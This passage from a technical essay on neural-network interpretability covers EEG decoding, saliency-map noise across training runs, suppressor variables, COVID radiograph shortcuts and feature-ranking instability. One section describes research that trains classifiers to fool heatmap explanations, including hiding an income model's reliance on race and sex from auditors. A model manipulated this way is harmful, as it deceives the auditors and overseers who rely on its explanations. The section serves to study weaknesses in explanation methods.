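Before visualising the deep network, Schirrmeister and colleagues mapped how the signal's power at each electrode and in each frequency band correlated with the movement. The results agreed with earlier research. When people moved a hand, power in the alpha band (7–13 Hz) fell over the areas that control the hands, more strongly on the opposite side of the brain. When they moved their feet, it fell near the top of the head. Power in the gamma band (71–91 Hz) rose in similar places. Because these maps were made without a network, they gave the researchers independent evidence of what the network could have found in the data.

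They then correlated the power in the stretch of signal that each unit receives with the unit's output. An untrained network gives such correlations too, so for each electrode and band they computed

$$\overline{|r_{\text{trained}}|} - \overline{|r_{\text{untrained}}|}$$

where $r$ is the correlation and the bar is an average over units. The subtraction removes what the architecture produces without any training, the same contribution that can put outlines into saliency maps. From layer to layer, the maps grew more similar to the ones made without a network.

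A correlation doesn't show that the network uses the power, since a unit may respond to something else that varies with it. Schirrmeister and colleagues therefore also added random amounts to the strength of each frequency at each electrode, without changing the timing of the waves, and recorded how the class scores changed. They did this 400 times. The network's accuracy on the altered signals stayed above 99.5% of its original value, so it could still recognise them. The scores responded most to the alpha, beta and gamma bands, with patterns over the head that the researchers expected for movements.

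They warn against reading these maps as facts about the brain. In the alpha band, for instance, more power on the right side of the head raised the network's score for "right hand". The network may be using those electrodes to cancel noise that reaches both sides of the head, so this does not mean that moving the right hand increases power there.

The warning also applies to their most interesting result, that the network's gamma-band maps were more sharply focused than the maps made without it. Schirrmeister and colleagues suggest that such visualisations might locate brain activity more precisely, but a network that relies on only a few of the informative electrodes will also produce a focused map, even if the activity is spread out.

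### A network that fell short

Sturm, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification*, interpreted a network that did not meet the standard. Ten people imagined one of two movements, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The comparison method, a simpler relative of FBCSP that uses a single frequency band, averaged 82.2%, while the network averaged 74.9% and did worse for eight of the ten people. The paper's abstract calls the two accuracies comparable, although its results section says the network's was lower overall.

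Overfitting is a likely cause. The network's first layer had more than 16 million weights for some of the people, and each person's training set contained between 28 and 224 trials. Sturm and colleagues do not report the accuracy on the training trials, which would show whether the network overfit.

They explained the network's decisions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and found the heatmaps "highly plausible". In trials that the network classified correctly and with confidence, the relevant electrodes lay over the areas that control movement. In other trials, electrodes at the front and back of the head also contributed, perhaps because of eye movements and visual activity. The heatmaps also closely resembled the patterns that the comparison method found.

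The detailed examples come from a person for whom the network got 94% and the comparison method 96%, so the requirement would give little reason to reject those maps. For another person, the network got 57% and the comparison method 81%. That person contributed only 72 trials, and random guessing would do at least as well as the network about one time in seven. A plausible heatmap from this network would be weak evidence about the person's brain, even though the comparison method's accuracy shows that the recordings contain usable information.

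Plausibility is also weaker evidence here than it seems. Sturm and colleagues used a form of LRP that multiplies each input by its weight, and the inputs already measured power between 9 and 13 Hz, a range in which movements leave a visible trace. Some of the expected pattern could therefore appear even with random weights. A map from an untrained network, like the one Schirrmeister and colleagues subtracted, would have shown how much of the pattern appears without training.

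### Whether explanations improve with accuracy

The accuracy requirement assumes that more accurate networks tend to give better explanations. In *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, Jia, Frank and colleagues (2021) tested this on two sets of photographs. One contains 11,788 pictures of 200 kinds of bird, each with a box drawn around the bird. The other contains 534 pictures with and without kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer. Experts marked the pixels that belong to the trees.

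Jia and colleagues trained seven networks on each set and made heatmaps with four explanation methods. A heatmap's overlap score is the probability that a random pixel inside the marked area has a higher value than a random pixel outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They correlated this score with test accuracy across the seven finished networks and across 50 stages of each network's training. For the training stages, the table gives the lowest and highest of the seven networks' correlations.

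| Explanation method | Birds, finished networks | Trees, finished networks | Birds, training stages | Trees, training stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.51–0.92 | 0.36–0.51 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.21–0.97 | 0.48–0.66 |
| GradientShap | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.59–0.97 | 0.39–0.78 |
| Backpropagation | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.64–0.95 | 0.39–0.80 |

Seven networks are too few to support Jia and colleagues' conclusion that the relationship is strong, although all the correlations are positive. With seven points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and only the 0.79 clearly does. The bird results also depend heavily on AlexNet, an old network that got 49.5% of the birds right while the others got between 61% and 77%. Without AlexNet, the published figures give correlations between −0.52 and 0.15. The bird results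 therefore show that a much worse network had worse heatmaps, but not that accuracy predicts overlap among reasonably good networks. For example, SqueezeNet got 61.4% of the birds right and had an overlap of 0.64 with gradient saliency, while VGG-11 got 71.7% right and had an overlap of only 0.52.

The correlations over training use more points, but these come from successive versions of the same network. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, whether or not one depends on the other. The lowest value, 0.21, may be a misprint, because the same network's overlap correlated at −0.95 with its loss.

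Every network classified the kahikatea photographs with a test accuracy above 92%, but the heatmaps barely distinguished the trees from the rest of the picture, with overlap scores of only 0.47 to 0.63. The networks may have relied on surroundings in which kahikatea often grow, or they may have used the trees and the explanation methods failed to show it. The overlap score can't be used to decide between these possibilities because it doesn't measure faithfulness. As with the ratings of CoinRun features, a faithful heatmap that highlights the background gets a low score.

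A much larger comparison found a different pattern. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared the gradient saliency maps of 84 ImageNet classifiers with maps of the features that people find important. The human maps came from an online game in which people revealed parts of a picture until their partner, a neural network, could recognise the object. Fel and colleagues expressed each network's similarity to the human maps as a percentage of the similarity between the maps of two groups of people.

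DenseNet121 came closest to the human maps, with 38% similarity. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, similarity fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, reached 22% similarity, the same as BagNet33, which was 63% accurate. Only 42 of the 84 networks did better than a single map used for every picture, which averaged everyone's choices and mostly highlighted the centre. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the same trade-off.

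The two studies are compatible if heatmaps improve as networks go from poor to fairly good and then stop improving or get worse. That would support using the accuracy requirement to exclude bad networks, but not to rank good ones. However, part of the decline could come from the explanation method, because plain gradients look like noise in deep networks, and this may be worse in the newest architectures. The most accurate networks may also use real features that people ignore, which a scientist hoping to discover something new would want to see.

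### Studies of tables of data

Two studies avoided human judgements of relevance by using tables of data instead of photographs. Liu and Udell, in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, used 25 datasets with two classes each. They trained logistic regressions, random forests and other models, none of them neural networks, on smaller and smaller parts of the training data. At each size they drew 200 random resamples and ranked the features by importance each time.

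Since the true rankings were unknown, they measured consistency with two scores. The first was the average agreement between pairs of rankings, with more weight on the top places. The second was the share of resamples that gave the most common top three features in the same order. The true top three can't appear more often than the most common one, so this share is an upper limit on how often the method finds the true top three.

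Both scores rose with accuracy. But Liu and Udell lowered accuracy by removing training data, and smaller samples make rankings less consistent anyway, as in the regression on noise. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether low accuracy or lack of data lowered the scores. Consistency is also weak evidence that a ranking is correct, since a program that always ranked the features alphabetically would get a perfect score.

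Wang, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 81 datasets from known formulas so they could compare explanations directly with the truth. They trained models with test accuracies from 70% to 90% on each dataset and checked whether SHAP scores gave the right direction for a feature's effect, for example whether increasing the feature raised or lowered the outcome. On a scale where 0.5 is close to guessing and 1 is perfect, the score rose by 0.104 on average for every five points of accuracy, or about 0.3 from the least to the most accurate group.

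This is the best evidence for the premise, although the researchers lowered accuracy partly by using less training data. They kept the amount of noise in the outcome constant, so low accuracy meant a poor model. Raw accuracies would not be comparable across real datasets with different amounts of noise, and each dataset would need its own reference accuracy.

High accuracy did not guarantee a good explanation. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues also searched many types of model for the most accurate one on each dataset. SHAP did well on average for these models, but on some datasets the correlation between its feature ranking and the true one dropped to about 0.5. The researchers attribute much of this to correlated features, which let equally accurate models rely on different inputs.

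### Choosing a network by its heatmaps

If good explanations and high accuracy go together, a researcher might use explanations to choose between networks. Jia and colleagues tried this on the kahikatea photographs. They trained each network on 20% of the pictures, saved it at 50 stages, and used another 10% to choose a stage. The score for a stage was

$$\alpha \times \text{accuracy} + (1-\alpha)\times\text{overlap}$$

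where $\alpha$ sets the weight on accuracy. They then measured accuracy on the remaining 70% and averaged over ten random splits.

With the best value of $\alpha$, six of the seven networks did better than with accuracy alone, but by less than one percentage point each. The seventh, SqueezeNet, did best with accuracy alone. These gains are slightly overstated because the best $\alpha$ is known only from the test results. Using overlap alone lowered Inception-V3's result by more than five points.

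A simple reason for the small gains is that 10% of the pictures is only about 53, so one picture changes the accuracy by almost two points. Many stages will therefore tie, and the overlap score can break the ties. It is harder to explain why, for AlexNet, expert markings on a tenth of those pictures (about five) helped as much as markings on all of them. If the markings carried much information about which stage would generalise, more of them should have helped more.

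Fel and colleagues also trained networks to produce human-like saliency maps by adding a loss term that penalises differences between a network's map and the human map for the same picture. In four architectures, this raised both accuracy and similarity to people, so the trade-off they had found between the two can be avoided.

Both approaches make the heatmaps less informative. Once researchers have selected or trained a network to highlight the expected features, its heatmaps are no longer independent evidence that those features matter.

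### How the requirement fails

The requirement is easy to meet if the comparison method is weak. Schirrmeister and colleagues acknowledge that FBCSP has many refined variants, which they did not test. Researchers also tend to put more effort into their own network than into the method they compare it with. When Schirrmeister retrained the residual network with several years of improvements, the FBCSP figure stayed at 82.1%. Even the strongest known method can miss the same information as the network. For example, both may reach the same accuracy by relying on power and ignoring the timing of the waves.

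**Data leakage** can let a network match the best known accuracy without learning the task. It occurs when information about the held-out answers influences the training or the choice of model. Schirrmeister and colleagues cut each trial into many overlapping windows to get more training examples, and they avoided leakage by testing on separate recordings. If they had instead divided the windows at random into training and test sets, the test set would have been full of near copies of training examples, which a network could have recognised without learning anything about movement. A flexible network would probably have gained more from this than FBCSP, so the comparison would have made the network look better than it was.

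Leakage can also occur through researchers' decisions. *Decoding Movement-Related Brain Activity* reports that the team made a few choices, such as which part of each trial to use, after seeing test results on both main datasets. They therefore applied the same settings to a third dataset. The deep network scored 0.598 there, FBCSP 0.599 and the shallow network 0.629 on kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, so the networks' performance had not depended on those choices.

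Even a network that generalises to new data may have learned something other than what the scientist wants to study. Eye movements produce strong low-frequency signals and can differ between tasks, so Schirrmeister and colleagues repeated their comparison without frequencies below 4 Hz. *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* describes a network that distinguishes alert from drowsy drivers and had outperformed conventional methods in earlier work. Some of its heatmaps highlighted noise from tense scalp muscles, which is common when people are alert, so it would be wrong to read them as maps of brain activity. Because muscle tension does predict alertness, testing the network on new recordings would not reveal the problem. Comparing its accuracy with another method's might not either, because that method could use the same noise.

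The requirement also does not test the explanation method. *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* tested seven methods on two EEG networks by setting short stretches of signal to zero and checking whether the network's output changed as the heatmap predicted. Gradient saliency, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation mostly did no better than random heatmaps. Gradient × input, integrated gradients, LRP and a related method did better, partly because of how the test works. In a linear model, setting an input to zero changes the output by exactly the weight times the input. Even these methods failed on some recordings. In one case, removing the electrode with the highest score should have lowered the probability the network assigned to its answer, but it rose from 0.60 to 0.98.

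Averages can hide people or classes for which the network has failed. In Sturm and colleagues' study, the networks scored about seven points below the comparison method on average, but individual results ranged from five points above it to 24 points below. Since they trained separate networks for different people, each network should meet the standard before anyone interprets its maps. This is difficult to check with little data. Schirrmeister and colleagues had about 160 test trials per person in their larger dataset, so an accuracy of 84% for one person is uncertain by almost six points either way. A difference that is not statistically significant may then mean only that the test was too small to detect a shortfall.

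Methods with similar overall accuracy can also make different kinds of mistake. On that dataset, the shallow network's accuracy was only about two points below FBCSP's, but it confused feet with rest 73 times, against 42 for FBCSP and 26 for the deep network. It confused the left hand with the feet only three times, so an explanation of how it tells feet from rest would deserve more suspicion than one of how it tells the left hand from the feet.

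Many tasks have no established benchmark, including those where a discovery would be most valuable. Researchers can then train several different kinds of model on the same data, as Wang, Ragodos and colleagues did, and require the network to match the best of them. If a random forest or a linear model does clearly better, the network has missed something, but outperforming them shows only that the network is better than the alternatives tried. Researchers can also train the network on increasing amounts of data. Held-out accuracy that is still rising when they reach the full dataset suggests that there was more to learn.

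## Why accurate networks can still give misleading explanations

A network can match the best known accuracy on held-out data and still produce a misleading explanation. This can happen because training runs differ by chance, the network uses some inputs only to cancel noise, the dataset contains coincidences, or many different functions reach the same accuracy. Often the explanation describes the network correctly, but people draw the wrong conclusions from it about the data.

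### Training randomness

Two training runs with the same data, architecture and settings produce different networks, because the weights start at random values and the training program presents the examples in random order. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) measured how much saliency maps differ between such networks. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The networks classified between 87.4% and 89.1% of the validation images correctly, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one over another.

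For each photograph they made a map from every network, then calculated the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the 30 values at each pixel $i$. Their signal-to-noise ratio compares the two over the whole image:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \mu_i^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

What the networks' maps have in common counts as signal, and their differences count as noise. Plain gradients had signal-to-noise ratios (SNR) between 0.44 and 0.59 across three architectures and two datasets, so the noise was about twice as large as the signal. If the noise is independent between networks, the maps of two networks have a cosine similarity of roughly $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1+\mathrm{SNR}^2)$, which is at most about 0.26 for these ratios. Images that the networks classified more confidently did not have higher ratios.

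The other methods varied too. The table gives average ratios on Imagenette. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
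| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

SHAP's low ratio doesn't make it a bad method because, as Woerl and colleagues point out, a method that follows its network closely will also show more of the differences between networks. Grad-CAM's high ratio may be partly an artefact, because in its usual form it sets negative values to zero. Even unrelated maps would score about 1.7 if their values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. But Grad-CAM maps from the last layer also visibly varied less, and Woerl and colleagues suggest using them when training many networks is too expensive.

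The starting weights and the order of the training examples both contribute to the noise. When all the networks started from the same weights and only the order differed, the ratio for gradients rose from 0.69 to 0.83, so much of the noise remained. Woerl and colleagues also varied the architecture, training small networks on pictures of clothing with one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters, 20 networks of each kind. Wider networks had higher ratios, and deeper ones had lower ratios. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling lowered the ratio most. One possible reason is that the loss of a one-layer linear classifier has a single minimum, so all training runs approach the same solution, while a non-linear network can reach many different ones.

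Averaging the maps of several networks reduces the noise. Write the map of network $k$ as $\mu + e_k$, where the $e_k$ are independent and average zero. The mean of $n$ maps still contains $\mu$, but the variance of its noise is only $\sigma^2/n$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{SNR}_n = \sqrt{n}\;\mathrm{SNR}_1$$

Averaging over 30 networks improves the ratio 5.5-fold, and averaging over 50 improves it about sevenfold. Raising a ratio from 0.59 to 3 takes about 26 networks, while raising it to 6 takes 104. Woerl and colleagues calculate that 50 networks would raise every method's ratio well above 1. Their estimate is slightly optimistic for the methods with the lowest ratios, because an average of 30 maps still contains some noise. Even gradient-like maps with nothing in common would have a ratio of about $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18. The lowest ratio they report, 0.25 for SHAP on CIFAR10, is not far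 above that.

Each gradient map describes its own network exactly, and it misleads only someone who takes it to describe the photographs. The average map is more useful to that person, but an engineer who has to approve one of the 30 networks needs that network's own map, including its peculiarities. Averaging also does not remove anything that every run reproduces, including the outlines that convolution produces even with random weights.

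Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks to separate three sources of chance. Networks in a group differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training examples, or the units that dropout switched off. The researchers compared attributions only where two networks predicted the same class, and counted how many top features they shared. Different starting weights lowered the overlap most on three tabular datasets, while the three sources had similar effects on two image datasets. They advise anyone who averages attributions to report the spread too, for example how often each feature ranks near the top, because the average can hide strong disagreement.

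Broad conclusions change less with retraining than detailed ones. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examined networks that plan routes for vehicles, trained from four random starts. The most important location matched between two networks only about half the time, but the most important family of features matched in 63% to 99% of cases, depending on the design. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) likewise found that comparisons based on rankings of whole image regions were stable across training runs.

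### Weights that cancel a disturbance

An explanation that every training run reproduces can still mislead. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurements of a person's brain:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Here $s$ is the signal of interest, such as whether the person is performing a task, and $d$ is an unrelated disturbance, such as the heartbeat. The best linear model subtracts the second measurement from the first, since $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so its weights are 1 and −1. The second measurement contains no information about the task, yet its weight is as large in magnitude as the first's because the model uses it to remove the heartbeat.

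The uninformative input can even get the larger weight. In another example, two classes differ in their average $x_1$ but not in their average $x_2$, and the noise in the two inputs is correlated. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for $x_1$ and only 0.04 for $x_2$. The best combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92 and gives $x_2$ twice the weight of $x_1$.

Other explanation methods have the same problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for several of them in a similar two-input case, and calls an input like $x_2$ a suppressor. Gradients, permutation importance, partial dependence plots and feature removal all assigned importance to the suppressor whenever the noise in the two inputs was correlated.

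To calculate permutation importance in the heartbeat example, suppose $s$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and $d$ has a variance of 4. The model makes no errors before shuffling. Shuffling $x_2$ among people replaces each person's heartbeat $d$ with someone else's, $d'$, so the output becomes $s + d - d'$ and the average squared error rises to $2 \times 4 = 8$. Shuffling $x_1$ raises it to 10. The two inputs therefore look almost equally important, even on fresh test data, although testing on fresh data revealed the useless features in the regression on noise. The importance of $x_2$ correctly shows that the model needs it, but doesn't show that $x_2$ is related to the outcome.

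The explanation is therefore faithful, and the error again concerns the data. Haufe and colleagues imagine this error leading a surgeon, who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut, to remove the wrong tissue. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor can change the model's output without changing anything in the real world, so suppressors are poor targets for advice or treatment. Suppressors may also explain the odd alpha-band result in Schirrmeister and colleagues' brain maps.

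For linear models, Haufe and colleagues offer a correction. If $w$ holds the weights, $\hat s = w^Tx$ is the output and $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, they replace the weights with the pattern

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}$$

Each element of the pattern measures how strongly the extracted signal appears in one input. In the heartbeat example, $\hat s = s$, which has no covariance with $x_2$, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$. The other example also gives zero for $x_2$. Brain researchers still use this correction, as in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

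For a least-squares fit, the corrected map $\Sigma_x w$ equals the covariance of each input with the outcome, which a scientist could calculate directly from the data without training anything. The correction can also miss inputs that matter only together. If two inputs are each 1 or −1 at random and the outcome is their product, neither has any covariance with the outcome, although together they determine it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues on such grounds that judging features one at a time is not enough.

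Non-linear networks can cancel disturbances too, but the formula doesn't apply to them directly. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) approximates the network with a linear model around one input, then converts that model's weights into a pattern. On a benchmark with known answers, this method credited fewer irrelevant features than other methods.

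Attribution alone can't distinguish a suppressor from an input that predicts the label by coincidence. *Feature salience* (2026) makes this point about watermarks in images. A network may use a watermark because it is more common in one class, or only to remove its effect on the pixels underneath, and the heatmap highlights it either way. Using the watermark to predict the class is much more dangerous, because the network will fail when that correlation no longer holds.

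### Shortcuts in the dataset

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a particular dataset but isn't reliably connected to what the researchers want to detect. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied networks that diagnose COVID-19 from chest radiographs. Many published networks had learned from positive images that came from different places than the negative ones, so any feature that distinguished the places also predicted the diagnosis.

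DeGrave and colleagues recreated this situation. They took 408 positive radiographs from a public collection assembled largely from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from a single hospital in the United States. Raw accuracy would mean little, because a program that labeled every image negative would be right 99.6% of the time. They instead chose among training stages by the probability that a positive image gets a higher score than a negative one. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same two sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

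The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images, 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative, which came from one region and one research team. These networks also did well on held-out images from their own dataset but badly on images from the other one. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, showed the same drop, so comparing the network with another method on the original test images would not have exposed the problem.

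Saliency maps gave a better indication. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image, arrows, and the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the sources. To check whether the networks used these letters, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The letters from the positive image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and those from the negative image lowered them. Both effects were significantly larger than those of swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top border of the image also raised the odds, because patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

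The maps accurately described the networks, at least where the researchers tested them. They also accurately reflected the dataset, in which the letters did predict the diagnosis. The benchmark, not the maps, misled people, because its held-out images shared the coincidences of the training images.

Testing at another hospital helps, but it catches only the shortcuts that fail there. Some differences in patients' positions occurred in both datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in both, which would help them predict the disease wherever it is more common in one sex. DeGrave and colleagues infer from the drop in performance and these surviving shortcuts that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease, but they did not measure this directly.

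Better data can remove particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that were each designed to detect one kind of shortcut. They could separate positive from negative images by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had put together. One of the three was the Spanish collection of positive images, which DeGrave and colleagues had combined with negative images from another collection. Combining collections can introduce differences that neither has on its own. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding more data of the same kind does not reliably solve the problem.

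### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even with a good dataset, accuracy doesn't determine the explanation. Suppose a table records the same temperature twice, so that $x_1 = x_2$ in every row, and the outcome equals the temperature. Then every function of the form

$$f_\lambda(x) = x_1 + \lambda(x_1 - x_2)$$

predicts perfectly, on training and held-out data alike. But its gradient is $(1+\lambda, -\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0$ all the credit goes to the first column, with $\lambda = -1$ all of it goes to the second, and with $\lambda = 10$ the scores are 11 and −10. The functions differ only for inputs that never occur. Something similar holds for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are closely related and most combinations of pixel values never appear.

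Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, exploited this freedom deliberately. They took three trained ImageNet classifiers and continued training them on a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(w) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}(w)$$

The first part is the usual classification loss. The second penalises heatmaps that differ from what the researchers want, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. In one version, the penalty was the squared difference between each heatmap and a fixed picture of a frame, so that the network would appear to look at the border of every photograph. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM. A map counts as fooled if its distance from the frame is below a threshold the researchers chose.

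| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Maps fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

The fooled maps came from validation images not used in the extra training. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points across all the manipulations. In another version, the researchers swapped the explanations of two classes, so the map for "African elephant" highlighted a fire engine in the same picture. This worked on about 95% of test pictures for VGG19 with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), but almost never for DenseNet121.

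To test whether one manipulated DenseNet121 had begun to use different parts of the image, Heo and colleagues disturbed regions of the image in different orders. Following the order given by the original network's heatmap damaged the manipulated network's predictions about as much as the original's. Following the new heatmap's order did less damage than a random order. The network was still relying on much the same regions as before, so in this case the new heatmap was wrong about the model itself. Such errors matter most to auditors, and Heo and colleagues also manipulated a classifier of people's incomes so that its explanation no longer showed reliance on race and sex.

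Networks can be trained to fool Grad-CAM even though it passed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, so passing those tests does not protect a method from manipulation. Using a second explanation method sometimes helps. The networks trained to fool Grad-CAM with a frame fooled LRP on fewer than 6% of images, although networks trained to fool LRP often changed Grad-CAM's explanations too. SmoothGrad was harder to fool, and networks that fooled it convincingly lost about ten percentage points of top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five best guesses.

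Ordinary training has no such goal, but it still picks one of the many functions that fit the data. Breiman called the existence of many equally accurate models with different accounts of the data the Rashomon effect. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that this effect limits every method of ranking features. A ranking is faithful if it reflects the model, stable if retraining doesn't change it, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. No ranking can be all three when two features are so strongly correlated that one training run relies more on the first and another more on the second. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features above the other, so if it stays the same across both runs, it is wrong about one of the runs.

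Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found that feature rankings changed with retraining in 68% of them. As with saliency maps, averaging over models helps. They calculate that it takes about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models to order two features, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in their average importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference between runs. When $\sigma$ is three times $\Delta$, 25 models are enough, but when it is ten times $\Delta$, it takes 271. If the two features are interchangeable, no number of models is enough, and they should be reported as tied.

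Explanations can also depend on the type of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same answers, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the SHAP rankings of the features had a correlation below 0.5. Most of the disagreement was between different types of model, such as decision trees and linear models. In a linear model, the SHAP score of a feature is $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, which can't depend on any other feature, while trees can represent interactions between features.

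"The same answers" here means the same yes or no. Two models can both output yes, one with a probability of 0.55 and the other with 0.99. SHAP usually explains that probability, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in the models' predictions. But models with identical probabilities can still have different explanations, as the example of the two temperature columns shows.

In these comparisons, each explanation can be right about its own model. The error is to present one model's ranking as the only account of what matters in the data. If two features always vary together, the data can't show which one affects the outcome, and only an experiment that changes one without the other could.

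Two methods can also disagree about a single network without either being wrong, if they measure a feature's contribution from different baselines. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, simulated an outcome that increases by one for each unit of a feature whose average value is 2. Gradient × input gave this feature an average contribution of about 2, because it measures from zero. When integrated gradients measured from the feature's average instead, the contributions were centred on zero.

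Some researchers try to limit which functions a network can learn, instead of explaining whichever one training produces. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with eight billion parameters that scores each possible next token as an exact sum of contributions from labelled concepts and a remainder. Its average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. To the extent that the concept labels are accurate, the exact sum prevents the kind of mismatch that Heo and colleagues created between a network and its heatmap. However, a different choice of concepts might have fitted the text equally well.

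## Using visualisations to find a badly trained network

Engineers often inspect a network because it performs badly. If they had to match the best known accuracy first, they would have to fix the network before they could inspect it. An engineer who is debugging needs only an explanation that is faithful to the network, however poor the network is, whereas a scientist studying the data also needs the network to be accurate. Low accuracy shows that something is wrong but not what, and a picture of the network's weights, or of its response to an image, might narrow down the cause.

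### Noisy filters

An old rule of thumb is to check the filters in the first convolutional layer of an image classifier. Each filter is a small grid of weights, for example 7 by 7 pixels in three colours. The weights line up with the pixels of the image, so software can draw the filter as a tiny colour picture. In a well-trained network, most of these pictures are smooth and show stripes, edges or patches of colour. If they look like static, the network may have trained for too short a time, or its regularisation may have been too weak to prevent overfitting.

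The way training changes a filter helps to explain the rule. With plain gradient descent, learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, each step replaces the filter $w$ with

$$(1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\sum_p \delta_p x_p$$

where $x_p$ is a patch of a training image and $\delta_p$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the filter's output on that patch. Training therefore adds and subtracts pieces of photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so what it adds tends to be smooth. The random starting weights look like static, which photographs hardly contain, so little except weight decay removes it. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, half the static is still there after about 139,000 steps, or 14 passes through ImageNet in batches of 128 photographs. Overfitting can add more noise, because a network that memorises gains from fine details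 that identify single photographs.

This rule doesn't apply to heatmaps. An untrained network's heatmaps can still outline the object, because the photograph or the explanation method can supply the shape. Its filters look untrained because a drawing of a filter contains only weights. Noise in a heatmap isn't a sign of poor training either, since the gradients of accurate deep networks are also noisy.

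Smooth filters are also weak evidence of good training, because the early layers of a network trained on random labels may look fine. Later layers are harder to check because, as *Visualizing Weights* explains, their filters have too many input channels to draw easily. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus trained, a second-layer filter has 96 input channels, compared with three for a first-layer filter.

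### A revised ImageNet classifier

Zeiler and Fergus used visualisations to improve a network that was already good. They copied the design that set the ImageNet record in 2012 and came within 0.1 percentage points of its published error. They then drew the first-layer filters and used DeconvNet to project second-layer activations back to pixels.

The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. Some were "dead", meaning inactive for every image. Such a filter gets no gradient through its ReLU, so training can't reactivate it. The second layer showed aliasing, a false pattern caused by sampling too coarsely. The network applied its first-layer filters only at every fourth pixel, and at that spacing, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels look the same as stripes that repeat every 20. Zeiler and Fergus therefore applied the filters at every second pixel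 and shrank them from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7.

| Network | Training error | Held-out error | Held-out top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2012 design | 35.1% | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Revised design | 33.1% | 38.4% | 16.5% |

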